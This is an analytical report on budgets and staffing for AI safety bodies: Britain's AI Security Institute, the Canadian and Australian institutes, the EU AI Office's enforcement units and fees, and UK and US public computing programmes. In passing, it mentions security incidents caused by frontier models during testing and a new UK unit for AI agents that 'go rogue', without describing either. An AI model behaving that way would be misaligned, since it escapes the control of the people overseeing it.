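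DSIT's claim that this would "maintain current operations" might be true if the £66 million included one-off costs, such as setting up equipment, but the department did not give that explanation. It also warned that all its figures were a guide and that it might move money between programmes.

DSIT's total research budget was to grow in real terms, to £58.5 billion over the four years, of which AISI's share was 0.4 per cent. ARIA's allocation was to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029/30. DSIT said it would look for chances to increase ARIA's allocation further, but made no such offer for AISI.

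Newspapers have since made the budget look bigger than it was. A September 2026 column, Mint's *AI oversight*, credits AISI with £240 million from the government "and an annual budget of about £66 million", as if it had received both at once. In May 2026, a copy of *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* on the website News Times gave AISI's total backing as £360 million. That matches neither £340 million, the sum of the founding £100 million and the £240 million, nor £406 million, the total if the £66 million for 2025/26 was separate money.

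### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 a routine revision of the department's spending plans raised AISI's budget for 2025/26 from £66 million to £69 million. DSIT's memorandum (2026) does not explain the increase, which made the coming drop to £60 million slightly steeper, at 13 per cent. It also shows no research spending by AISI in 2024/25, on the grounds that AISI was "established at the start of 2025-26". The institute had been testing models for well over a year by then, so this must reflect how the department classified the money. The accounts therefore cannot show whether £66 million was a rise or a cut.

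The actual change came on 24 October, when HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million. The Treasury did not state in its release how many years the money covers, although it gave a three-year period for the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. The annual increase depends heavily on how many years the £120 million is spread over. The table again assumes 2.5 per cent inflation, and that the new money starts in 2027/28 on top of the planned £60 million a year.

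| If the £120 million covers | Yearly budget while it lasts (£ million) | Budget in 2029/30, in 2025/26 prices (£ million) | Change from 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 180 | 54.4 | −18% |
| Three years | 100 | 90.6 | +37% |
| Five years | 84 | 76.1 | +15% |

Even in the three-year case, AISI would need about £33 million of the money just to bring its budget for those years back to its 2025/26 value in real terms, leaving £87 million for anything new.

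The request behind the increase is only partly public. techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, had asked for "greater" AISI funding in its Budget submission. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the £120 million "a welcome win" but does not give the amount requested. Almost any increase would satisfy a request for "greater" funding, so this one was met only in the weakest sense.

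AISI also has trouble justifying a request for more money by comparing itself with other institutes. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that in September a Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally". CAISI's supporters can point to Britain when they ask Congress for money, but AISI has no larger body to point to, and a Treasury official could use the comparison as a reason to refuse. AISI therefore needs a bottom-up estimate more than its American counterpart does.

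Hiring may limit what AISI can do with the money. If it keeps adding between two and three technical staff a month, another hundred will take more than three years. The same Budget created competitors that will want people with much the same skills. techUK counts at least £415 million for AI security, of which AISI gets less than a third. The rest includes money for an AI Biosecurity Lab and a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in national infrastructure. The Budget also gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

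### The regulators' £10 million

AISI tests models but does not regulate anyone. Existing regulators oversee how people and companies use AI in Britain. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. Sunak's government preferred to rely on these regulators instead of passing an AI law, and in February 2024 it offered them £10 million to prepare.

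At least 13 regulators have responsibilities involving AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). An equal split would give each about £770,000. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for seven or eight people for one year. After that, the regulator would have to fund them itself or let them go.

In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the government's funding offer to regulators "clearly insufficient" and compared it with what leading AI developers earn in Britain alone. It wanted the next government to agree further funding with the regulators and to consider a levy on the industry, but it did not propose a figure for ministers to accept or reduce. After the general election that July, the decision passed to a Labour government, which had not made the original offer.

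Regulators were still asking for money in February 2026, when three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said resources were the greatest hurdle. The commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. She said the budget had lost 35 per cent of its value. Restoring that value would take about £26.3 million a year, and the extra £9.2 million for this one regulator would use up nearly all of the £10 million in a single year.

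Regulators that charge fees are better protected. In its memorandum, DSIT expected the Information Commissioner's Office to receive about £100 million in fees in 2025/26, almost six times the equality commission's budget. The levy suggested by the science committee would extend an arrangement British regulators already use, but companies could reasonably object to paying for duties that Parliament has not yet defined.

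In September 2026 the human rights committee called for a new law and a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The regulators who gave evidence had instead asked for more money and a body to coordinate them, and said that the law on AI and discrimination was largely adequate. Existing regulators have an interest in opposing a rival for funds and staff, but they and the committee also disagree because they are looking at different problems. The Equality Act applies when an employer's recruitment software discriminates, so the commission mainly needs people to investigate. But if a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, no British regulator, however large its staff, can test it before release or stop it from going on sale.

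The government was due to reply by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. That month the Commons business and science committee also called for a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to pause risky training and block releases. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that AISI would supply technical evidence. The committee noted that AISI already depends on its ability to attract talent. A second body would have to recruit its own technical staff or rely on AISI's, and either would increase demand for the people AISI is trying to hire. If ministers accept the idea, the regulator's first budget will deserve more scrutiny than the £10 million got, because later budgets will start from it.

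### Canada and Australia

By November 2024, an international network included ten equivalents of AISI, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. In Canada and Australia, experts had publicly asked for an institute before the government agreed to fund one.

On 3 November 2023, a day after the British announcement and just after the Bletchley Park summit, Bengio said of a Canadian institute, "I think we need that," but did not say how big it should be. *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was already considering one. Bengio was unusually well placed to ask, since he co-chaired the Canadian government's AI advisory council and sat on the British taskforce's board.

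Canada's federal budget of April 2024 gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and the institute opened that November. At C$1.75 to the pound, this is just under £6 million a year, about a tenth of AISI's planned £60 million. Britain's example seems to have helped persuade Canada to have an institute, but Canada clearly did not match Britain's funding. Canada can use what larger institutes publish, so the smaller sum does not necessarily mean that ministers took the risk less seriously.

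Australia took longer to fund an institute. In May 2024 it signed a statement in Seoul in which ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science through institutes or similar bodies. In March 2025, before a general election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published an open letter in which experts asked the next government to create a well-resourced institute. The government announced one in November 2025 and put A$29.9 million towards it in its National AI Plan the following month. That is about £15 million at A$2 to the pound. Even if Australia spent it all in one year, it would be less than a quarter of AISI's budget for 2025/26.

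The Australian campaigners relied mainly on the promise their government made in Seoul. This is a good way to get an institute founded, because a government that has signed an international statement finds it awkward not to act on it. But it gives the government little reason to fund the institute well, since even a very small one would keep the promise.

### Champions and public attention

One explanation for why Britain was so much more generous at the start is that Sunak personally championed the institute. His advisers knew the heads of the AI companies, and the taskforce reported straight to him. Another is timing. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and the Cabinet had discussed the technology the week before the £100 million announcement, according to TechStory.

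Timing alone cannot explain Britain's funding, because every rich country experienced the same burst of attention to AI and none of the others in this comparison provided anything close to £100 million. The explanation that credits champions also has a problem, because the money came before the safety mission. The most plausible explanation is that public excitement made money available for AI of some kind, and people close to the prime minister then directed it towards safety.

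Britain's institute also benefited from the prime minister's control over spending. President Biden's administration founded CAISI in the same month as AISI, but needed Congress to fund it. Canada's government controls spending much as Britain's does and still chose a small budget, so such control evidently does not produce a large institute unless somebody in charge wants one.

Once Britain's institute was established, it could survive the loss of its champions. Sunak lost office in July 2024 and de Zoete left at the same time, yet the Labour government kept AISI and planned four more years of funding. But that plan, made in a fairly quiet year for AI, let the budget shrink. The increase came in October 2026, after a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. The Straits Times linked the new money to those incidents and to flaws in the programming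 language PHP, which had led governments and companies to shut down websites two days before the announcement. The PHP flaws probably came too late to determine a sum in a Budget due the following week, but the summer's incidents came early enough to do so.

This pattern of a large founding sum, a plan for flat funding and another jump after a shock fits punctuated equilibrium well. A champion may also have played a part, because AISI had gained a new one by then. Prime minister Andy Burnham had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table by early September. In LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, Burnham says he "had to be persuaded" to do so and is "extremely relieved" that he did. The incidents may have raised Narayan's standing, and Narayan may have made sure the response included money for AISI. The letter from AISI's directors,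 which Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, cannot have influenced a Budget delivered a month earlier.

Four countries are too few to separate these causes. They differ in wealth, in who controls spending, in how many AI companies they have and in when they acted, and only Britain had a large founding budget. The comparison does show that neither public attention nor a request for an institute guarantees a large one. It is still unclear how much of Britain's £100 million was due to Sunak, or whether another prime minister would have spent it on public service chatbots.

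## Staffing records: the European Union's AI Office

The AI Office had about 145 staff in August 2026, but only half worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The regulation and compliance unit deals with the Act's general rules, and the safety unit checks how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The other four units mostly promote AI in fields such as robotics and health, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The Office can look badly understaffed or reasonably large, depending on which of these staff are counted.

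### How many people work there

In early 2024 the Commission planned an office of about 100 people. It would recruit 80 and transfer 20 from within the Commission, according to minutes described in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024). By May the planned total had risen to 140, but the Commission still had to recruit some 80 of them (Kroet, 2024). The total seems to have grown because the Commission now counted about 60 people who already worked in the AI unit from which it formed the Office.

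In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), the MEP Axel Voss complained that about 30 of the Office's roughly 85 staff were working on the AI Act by December 2024. He wrote that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act a year earlier and now appeared to be spreading them across the whole Office. The total had passed 125 by about September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the Office planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year.

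Reported staff numbers for 2026 are inconsistent. Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, and a Commission official put the total at about 145 in August. But The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gave around 125 in October. The Commission's web page still listed "more than 125" in May 2026, the same figure Transformer had reported months before. The page was probably out of date, and the newspaper's figure may come from it. If the newspaper's figure were current, the Office would have lost about 20 people in two months while it was recruiting.

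Counts of the safety unit also differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people in late July. A few days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, put it at 37. Virkkunen had earlier said the unit had more than 40 people. In September the New York Times said it had about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for both enforcing units together.

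| Date | Whole Office | Two enforcing units | Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60, with 140 planned | — | — | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | — | Voss |
| About September 2025 | Over 125 | — | — | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | Over 140 | — | Over 40 | Agence Europe |
| August 2026 | About 145 | 71 | 37 | Dagens PS, Politis, tportal |

(The figure of 60 for May 2024 is the planned total minus the posts still to fill.)

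Voss did not name the units in which his 30 people worked, so his count may not cover exactly the same units as the later count of 71. If it does, the enforcing units more than doubled in 20 months and took about 41 of the 60 people the Office added in that time. Voss had a point in 2024, when barely a third of the staff worked on the Act, but most of the hiring since then has gone to enforcement.

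The AI Office as a whole has grown by about 85 people since May 2024, so two years on, the Commission appears to have kept its promise of 80 extra staff. But if all 80 were meant to work on the Act, it is still far short of that number.

### A request with a number and a deadline

Voss wanted the two enforcing units to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025. This was a much larger request than 200 for the whole Office, because the count excluded staff who promote AI or work on international affairs. The request was also unusually easy to check, because he named the units and the date.

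Besides the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, he cited Britain's AISI. It then had more than 150 staff, five times as many as worked on the AI Act in Brussels, although it had no law to enforce. This comparison could understate how many staff the Commission needs, because a regulator that can fine companies needs lawyers and investigators as well as people who test models. It could also overstate the number, because AISI does a good deal of research that the Commission can read without repeating.

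The two units had 71 people in August 2026, having closed 24 per cent of the gap between Voss's starting figure of 30 and his target of 200. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across both units during 2027, according to Politis. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have 111 people and 48 per cent of the gap will be closed, two years after his deadline.

The Commission came closest to answering him in November 2025, when it wrote in the financial statement for the Digital Omnibus that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". It was arguing for more staff to do new work, but it also implied that the Office already had enough people for its existing work, including on general-purpose models. The Commission gave no calculation to support this. It was also guessing at the workload, because it made the judgement nine months before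 it could compel any model developer to cooperate.

Since then most requests have been vaguer. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, called on the Commission to guarantee the Office political backing, independence, resources and technical staff. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what AI companies claim about their compute use and test results. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), gives no staff number. The main exception is the figure of 160 by 2030 associated with Pour Demain, which eight think tanks backed in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). The Commission can present its 40 new posts as a response to the vaguer requests, but they fall well short of Voss's and the think tanks' numbers.

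### How the Commission works out what it needs

EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024) shows that the Commission budgeted €760,000 a year for staff in its digital department when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. In its latest statement, the Commission puts the cost of an official at €188,000 a year, so the 2021 budget would cover about four people at that rate. In 2024, the Commission wanted to recruit 80. Part of the increase reflects the later rules on general-purpose models.

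In the more detailed Omnibus statement, the Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents. It would move existing staff to fill 15 of these: five officials, five contract staff with legal or procedural expertise, three contract staff for the regulatory sandbox, and two people to manage computer systems. The other 38 would be new.

Press reports give different numbers for what looks like one expansion. MLex's figure of 53 posts includes the 15 people who already work at the Office. Fortune (2026) reported only the expansion of 38, and Politis's "approximately 40" is probably the same 38, rounded. Adding these figures together would count the same posts two or three times.

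All 38 would be contract staff or experts on loan from national governments, not permanent officials. The Commission estimates that each would cost about €101,000 a year, little more than half the cost of an official. Using temporary staff also avoids the limit on official posts in the EU budget. But it means the Commission is offering temporary jobs to people whom AI companies want to hire.

The statement clearly lists the Office's tasks, including requesting documents and source code, handling complaints and imposing penalties, but the Commission does not show how many people each task needs. It proposes to track the number of AI systems under the Office's supervision but does not forecast that number, and it left the table for outputs and their costs blank. A member state that wanted to cut the 53 posts to 40 could not work out from the statement which tasks the Office would have to drop.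 The Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI has faults, but it allows that kind of calculation.

The money comes from Digital Europe, an EU programme that also pays for supercomputing and cybersecurity. The Commission used the same source to set up the Office in 2024, which led diplomats from several countries, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, to ask how it would redistribute the money. They also wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra money from the seven-year budget. For the Omnibus posts, it planned to use the programme's administrative funds in 2026 and its AI funds in 2027. It justified this by saying that the new staff, who will investigate AI companies, would serve the programme's aim of "accelerating AI development and deployment in Europe".

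The planned amounts are small, at €4.1 million for 2026 and €7.7 million for 2027. The 2027 sum needs approval in the yearly budget, which gives the European Parliament some influence. But the Commission assigns the posts, so Parliament could vote for more money without getting a bigger safety unit.

### Why approved posts stayed empty

The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year in 2025, according to Transformer, far less than leading AI companies pay. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other field. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave managers little room to improve an offer.

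Pay is a weaker explanation for why AISI hired faster, because the two employers may offer their best-paid researchers similar take-home pay. AISI's top salary is £145,000 (about $196,000), compared with $120,000 at the Office. But British income tax and national insurance take nearly two fifths of the AISI salary, leaving about $120,000, while EU staff pay very little tax.

Hiring also takes several months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. Two recruitment rounds for technology specialists, in March and July 2024, brought in 27 people. The Office did not advertise for legal and policy specialists until that December, ten months after the Commission's decision took effect. Many jobs in an enforcement team are legal, so this delay probably mattered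 as much as the shortage of engineers.

The Commission can hire only EU citizens. AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and it is based in London, where many AI researchers already live. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, which limits even an employer with room to hire more. She said many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as Paris and London to Brussels.

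Managers also face pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though Baneth did not think any fixed rule required it. The EU's staff regulations call for recruitment on the broadest possible geographical basis but bar the Commission from reserving posts for particular nationalities. A manager can therefore choose the best candidate regardless of country, but may have to spend time defending a team with too many people from one country.

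The Office's senior posts stayed vacant the longest. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out that more than 100 days after the Office was set up, it had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. They worried that the Commission would look for the adviser among its own staff, where it was unlikely to find a leading AI scientist. By a similar stage, they wrote, CAISI had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. They argued that good researchers want to work for someone whose judgement they respect, so a vacancy at the top makes every other post harder to fill.

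The Commission has since filled both posts, along with some of the others.

| Posts | When they were vacant or planned | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the safety unit | Vacant from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 | Matthieu Delescluse, since January 2026 |
| Lead scientific adviser | Applications closed in December 2024 | Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, appointed |
| 35 additional staff | Planned for the end of 2025 | Net growth of about 20 |
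| About 40 contract posts in the enforcing units | Advertised in 2026 | Expected to become available during 2027 |

Petropoulos and Reddel got half of what they wanted. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* also confirms the appointment of Abate, a computer scientist from outside the Commission. Delescluse is a long-serving official who worked on telecommunications policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. Someone who knows the Commission's procedures may still be better than an outside scientist at getting posts approved and filled. For a year and a half before Delescluse's appointment, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the Office, ran the safety unit alongside her main job.

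The Office has attracted some strong technical staff, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two staff members moved to AISI in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had once tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission early that year and has since left. The unit has 37 people, so a few departures can cancel out a recruitment round.

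### How absorptive capacity limits growth

The 40 posts planned for 2027 show how a body can have money it is unable to use. If the Commission made all 40 available in January and the enforcing units kept growing by two people a month, they would fill the last post in August 2028. The new recruits would provide only about 13 years of work during 2027 instead of 40, leaving about two thirds of the money for their pay unspent. To fill every post by the end of 2027, the units would have to add more than three people a month.

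A budget official who saw that surplus might conclude that the Office had asked for too much and cut its next request. The Office would then have fewer posts than it needs just as its recruitment began to catch up. It could avoid this by spreading the new posts over two years, but then it would have to explain why an urgent need could wait.

The Commission's hiring is already behind schedule. In the Omnibus statement, it assumed that the extra staff would start around the middle of 2026 and set aside half a year's pay for them. In August it was still advertising posts that it expected to become available in 2027. Its recruitment procedures may not be the only cause of the delay, since negotiators reached a political agreement on the Omnibus only in May 2026. The delay also matters less because the same package moved most rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later.

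Slow hiring explains only a small part of the shortfall against Voss's figure. The Office planned to have about 160 people by the end of 2025 but had about 145 in August 2026. Even if all of the roughly 15 vacancies were in the enforcing units, they would account for only about 12 per cent of the 129 people those units lacked. The Commission had never planned to hire most of the rest.

The past rate of hiring isn't a fixed limit either. The whole Office grew by more than four people a month between December 2024 and September 2025, then by about two a month until August 2026. It may have hired quickly in the first period because it had approved posts to fill. But officials who expect recruitment to be slow may ask for fewer posts, in which case slow hiring would account for more than 12 per cent of the gap.

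Farrell, of Pour Demain, says the Commission needs a different administrative approach as well as more money. He wants it to offer competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. The decision to use contract posts for the whole expansion goes against his call for secure contracts. It probably made the posts easier to approve but will make them harder to fill.

### A fee for platforms but not for AI models

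The Commission charges companies an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, but it has no equivalent fee under the AI Act. The fee applies to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and is capped at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide annual net income. A company with a net income of €10 billion therefore pays at most €5 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing.

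The AI Office has no equivalent fee for general-purpose models. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed a much narrower fee. Providers that apply to the Commission for a compulsory independent assessment of a high-risk AI system before selling it would pay for that assessment. The fee would not cover investigations, complaints or tests of general-purpose models. In the Commission's staffing table, the column for posts financed from fees is empty for all 38 new posts.

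According to Uuk, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI falls under the platform fee. But the fee pays for supervising ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, not for checking the model behind it under the AI Act.

A fee would cost the industry little. At the Omnibus rate of €101,000 for contract staff, the 129 extra people needed to reach Voss's target would cost about €13 million a year. If they were all officials, they would cost about €24 million, before compute, offices or outside experts. With the fee, the Commission could expand the enforcing units without taking money from supercomputers or waiting for the next seven-year budget.

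The platform fee also has faults that the Commission would have to avoid. Its profit-based limit would exempt any AI developer that makes a loss, however risky its models. A limit based on turnover, which the AI Act already uses for fines, would avoid this. The Commission would also need a secure legal basis. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the decisions stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

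AI companies could object that they would be paying for a regulator whose workload nobody has measured. A fee also would not fix nationality rules or slow recruitment, but these affect the platform team too. If that team reached its promised 200 people under the same staff rules, those rules cannot be the main reason the AI Act's enforcing units had only 71 people in August 2026.

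## Requests for public computing power

Finance ministries treat requests for compute differently from requests for staff. An AI safety body can hire evaluators one at a time, but a government buying a supercomputer has to commit hundreds of millions of pounds at once.

Salaries recur, so a treasury that agrees to 50 new posts raises its spending in later years too. A supercomputer is mostly a one-off cost, and Britain's Treasury budgets for such investment separately from day-to-day spending. It can put off the purchase without making anyone redundant. Chips also improve so fast that the same money buys a more powerful machine a year later, though the country loses a year of use by waiting. Computing hardware typically lasts five to seven years, according to the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), so the government will soon face the same decision again.

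Scientists and companies want the same public computers as AI safety bodies. They can argue for them by citing new drugs, climate models and economic growth, so a request for computing power has much broader support than a request for model evaluators. Once a computer is running, though, scientists and companies compete with AI safety bodies for time on it.

### What Britain's advisers asked for in 2023

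Zoubin Ghahramani, who chaired the review, was a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google. His panel found that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. In March 2023 it asked for at least 3,000 top-specification AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, by that summer. It also asked for a supercomputer for science and industry, with 250 petaflops immediately and at least one exaflop by 2026. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand times more.) *Future of compute review*, a submission of evidence, had asked the panel to look at extra compute for academics, especially those working on beneficial uses of AI and on AI safety. The panel's recommendation on AI compute did not reserve any for safety.

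In the Budget nine days later, the government promised to invest "in the region of £900 million", subject to "the usual business case processes", as quoted in *UK Exascale comes a big step closer* by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. A week later, the science minister, George Freeman, repeated the condition and said the timetable would come "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023).

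The £900 million included £100 million for AI chips in a new network called the AI Research Resource. The UK government tripled this to £300 million on 1 November, as the Bletchley Park summit opened, according to its *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. Most of this, £225 million, was for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,000 Nvidia chips. The rest of the network was Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. The government had meanwhile chosen Edinburgh for the exascale supercomputer, and later that autumn it promised the AI Research Resource another £500 million.

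### £1.3 billion that no budget contained

A month after winning the July 2024 general election, Labour shelved £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and the additional £500 million for AI compute, the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported. The science department blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". The same week, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had claimed that her predecessors left a £22 billion hole in the public finances, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment*. The original £300 million survived because the department had already distributed it, City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported.

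Peter Kyle, the science secretary, later told a House of Lords committee that he had not cut the supercomputer, because it "did not exist in the first place", and that nobody had been able to show him a departmental document confirming the funding (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). When the news broke in August, the Conservatives had said that officials expected the department to underspend its budget that year, the BBC reported.

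Both sides could be right. An underspend in one year cannot pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run, and the Budget had stated from the start that the project still needed approval. But a new government can choose to fund its predecessor's promises, and the University of Edinburgh had relied on this promise when it spent £31 million on a building. In Wildavsky's terms, the £1.3 billion was never part of the base, so ministers could drop it without taking money from anyone who was already spending it.

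UK support for supercomputing had been interrupted before the 2024 decision. Coveney writes in *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* that the science minister David Willetts released about £600 million for supercomputing around 2010, after scientists lobbied him, but that the momentum disappeared when he left office. After the 2024 decision, Coveney and Highfield (2024) argued in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* for a plan that could outlast individual governments.

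### Twenty times as much by 2030

Just before shelving the projects, the department had asked Matt Clifford to write an AI plan that would cover infrastructure. His AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for the AI Research Resource to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* complained that the plan did not mention exascale and did not seem to be based on a proper study of what the country needed. The second complaint is reasonable, because the target was a multiple of existing capacity and would have doubled if Isambard-AI had been twice as large.

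The June 2025 spending review funded the expansion as part of the £2 billion for the Action Plan that Civil Service World reported. It also revived the Edinburgh machine, with up to £750 million. In July, the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) described a different package of "up to £2 billion" for public compute, which covers Edinburgh but not AISI's £240 million. Both packages appear to include the money for the AI Research Resource, so adding them would count that money twice.

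According to the roadmap, over £1 billion will expand the AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". This unit counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use, whereas scientific simulations need more precise calculations. Isambard-AI provides 21 AI exaFLOPS, but on the ordinary measure it reaches only a little over 200 petaflops, about a fifth of the speed of the exascale machine that the 2023 panel wanted.

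Meeting the target also depends on falling prices. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per AI exaFLOPS, while the expansion budget allows roughly £2.5 million for each of the 399 the government plans to add. At Isambard-AI's price, £1 billion would buy about 93 and bring the total to 114, or 27 per cent of the target. Newer chips will be cheaper for the same performance, and the government hopes for private partners, so it may still reach 420. But if prices fall more slowly than the budget assumes and the government spends only the £1 billion, it would provide less computing power than requested despite meeting the funding request.

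### What Britain had in 2026

| What advisers asked for | What the government did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3,000 AI accelerators by summer 2023 | Isambard-AI, with 5,444, opened fully in summer 2025 | Met, two years late |
| 250 petaflops for science and industry at once | Shelved the Edinburgh machine in August 2024, funded it in June 2025 and now plans to open it in 2027 | Postponed |
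| At least one exaflop by 2026 | Plans a machine that would have ranked in the world's top five in 2025 | Postponed, perhaps trimmed |
| A national compute roadmap by spring 2024 | Published one in July 2025 | Postponed |
| Twenty times the AI Research Resource by 2030 | Promised over £1 billion | Met in money, with the machines still to come |
| Access to enough compute for AISI | Promised priority access in 2023 and dedicated access in 2025, without an amount | Met in principle only |

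The Edinburgh machine may turn out smaller than the panel wanted. Only three systems on the June 2025 Top500 list had reached an exaflop, so a computer could rank in the top five without being that powerful.

The request for accelerators was the most successful. UKRI, the main public funder of British research, links the money directly to the review in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. The government had said the new machines would be running from summer 2024, but users could not access the full Isambard-AI system until August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Even so, Britain got 80 per cent more accelerators than the panel's minimum. This was also the cheapest of the hardware requests, and the only one for which the department had paid out the money before the election.

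In mid-2026 Isambard-AI was still the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer and ranked 13th in the world, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Node to Node*. An unofficial map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, put published capacity that June at 22 AI exaFLOPS, with 21 in Bristol and one in Cambridge. That is 5 per cent of the 2030 target. Steady growth from 2025 would have required about 38 AI exaFLOPS by June 2026. However, supercomputers add capacity in large steps, and the roadmap expects yearly spending to rise to over £300 million in 2029, so the slow start does not prove that the programme is late. But it means the government will buy most of the computing power after the next general election, which is due by August 2029, and the last change of government stopped this kind of spending.

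### The American request for $2.6 billion

In 2020 Congress asked for a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computers, data and training for researchers outside the big technology companies. In its 2023 plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, the NAIRR Task Force estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years and listed AI safety, auditing and testing among the fields that would benefit.

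Under the estimate, the government would buy $750 million of computing and other resources every two years, or $2.25 billion over six years. Running the system would cost $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million a year, bringing the six-year total to between $2.61 billion and $2.67 billion. The resources bought each time would last six years, so the first set would need replacing just as the plan ended. Congress would in effect be agreeing to spend about $375 million a year on these purchases indefinitely.

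The task force wanted several agencies to buy the resources with their own appropriations. This would have spread the cost but required more than one appropriations subcommittee to agree. Federal News Network reported that the NAIRR could have begun operating within 21 months if Congress had provided enough money.

Instead, on President Biden's orders, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. It gave researchers time on existing government supercomputers and on equipment donated by companies. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia $30 million in computing and software, together about 2 per cent of the task force's estimate. The task force had also suggested a pilot, but wanted it to run while the full resource was being built. Biden requested $30 million for the pilot for fiscal 2025, about 7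 per cent of the full plan's average yearly cost, but Congress never passed the regular spending bills for that year.

Members of both chambers introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make the NAIRR permanent, in July 2023. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the bill on CAISI, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Like the CAISI bills, it would give the programme a legal basis but no money.

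The Trump administration kept the plan for the NAIRR but scaled it down. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR operation, and the National Science Foundation then invited bids to run an operations centre for up to about $35 million. The NAIRR entered 2026 as a pilot with plans for a permanent manager, but still without the $2.25 billion requested for computers and other resources.

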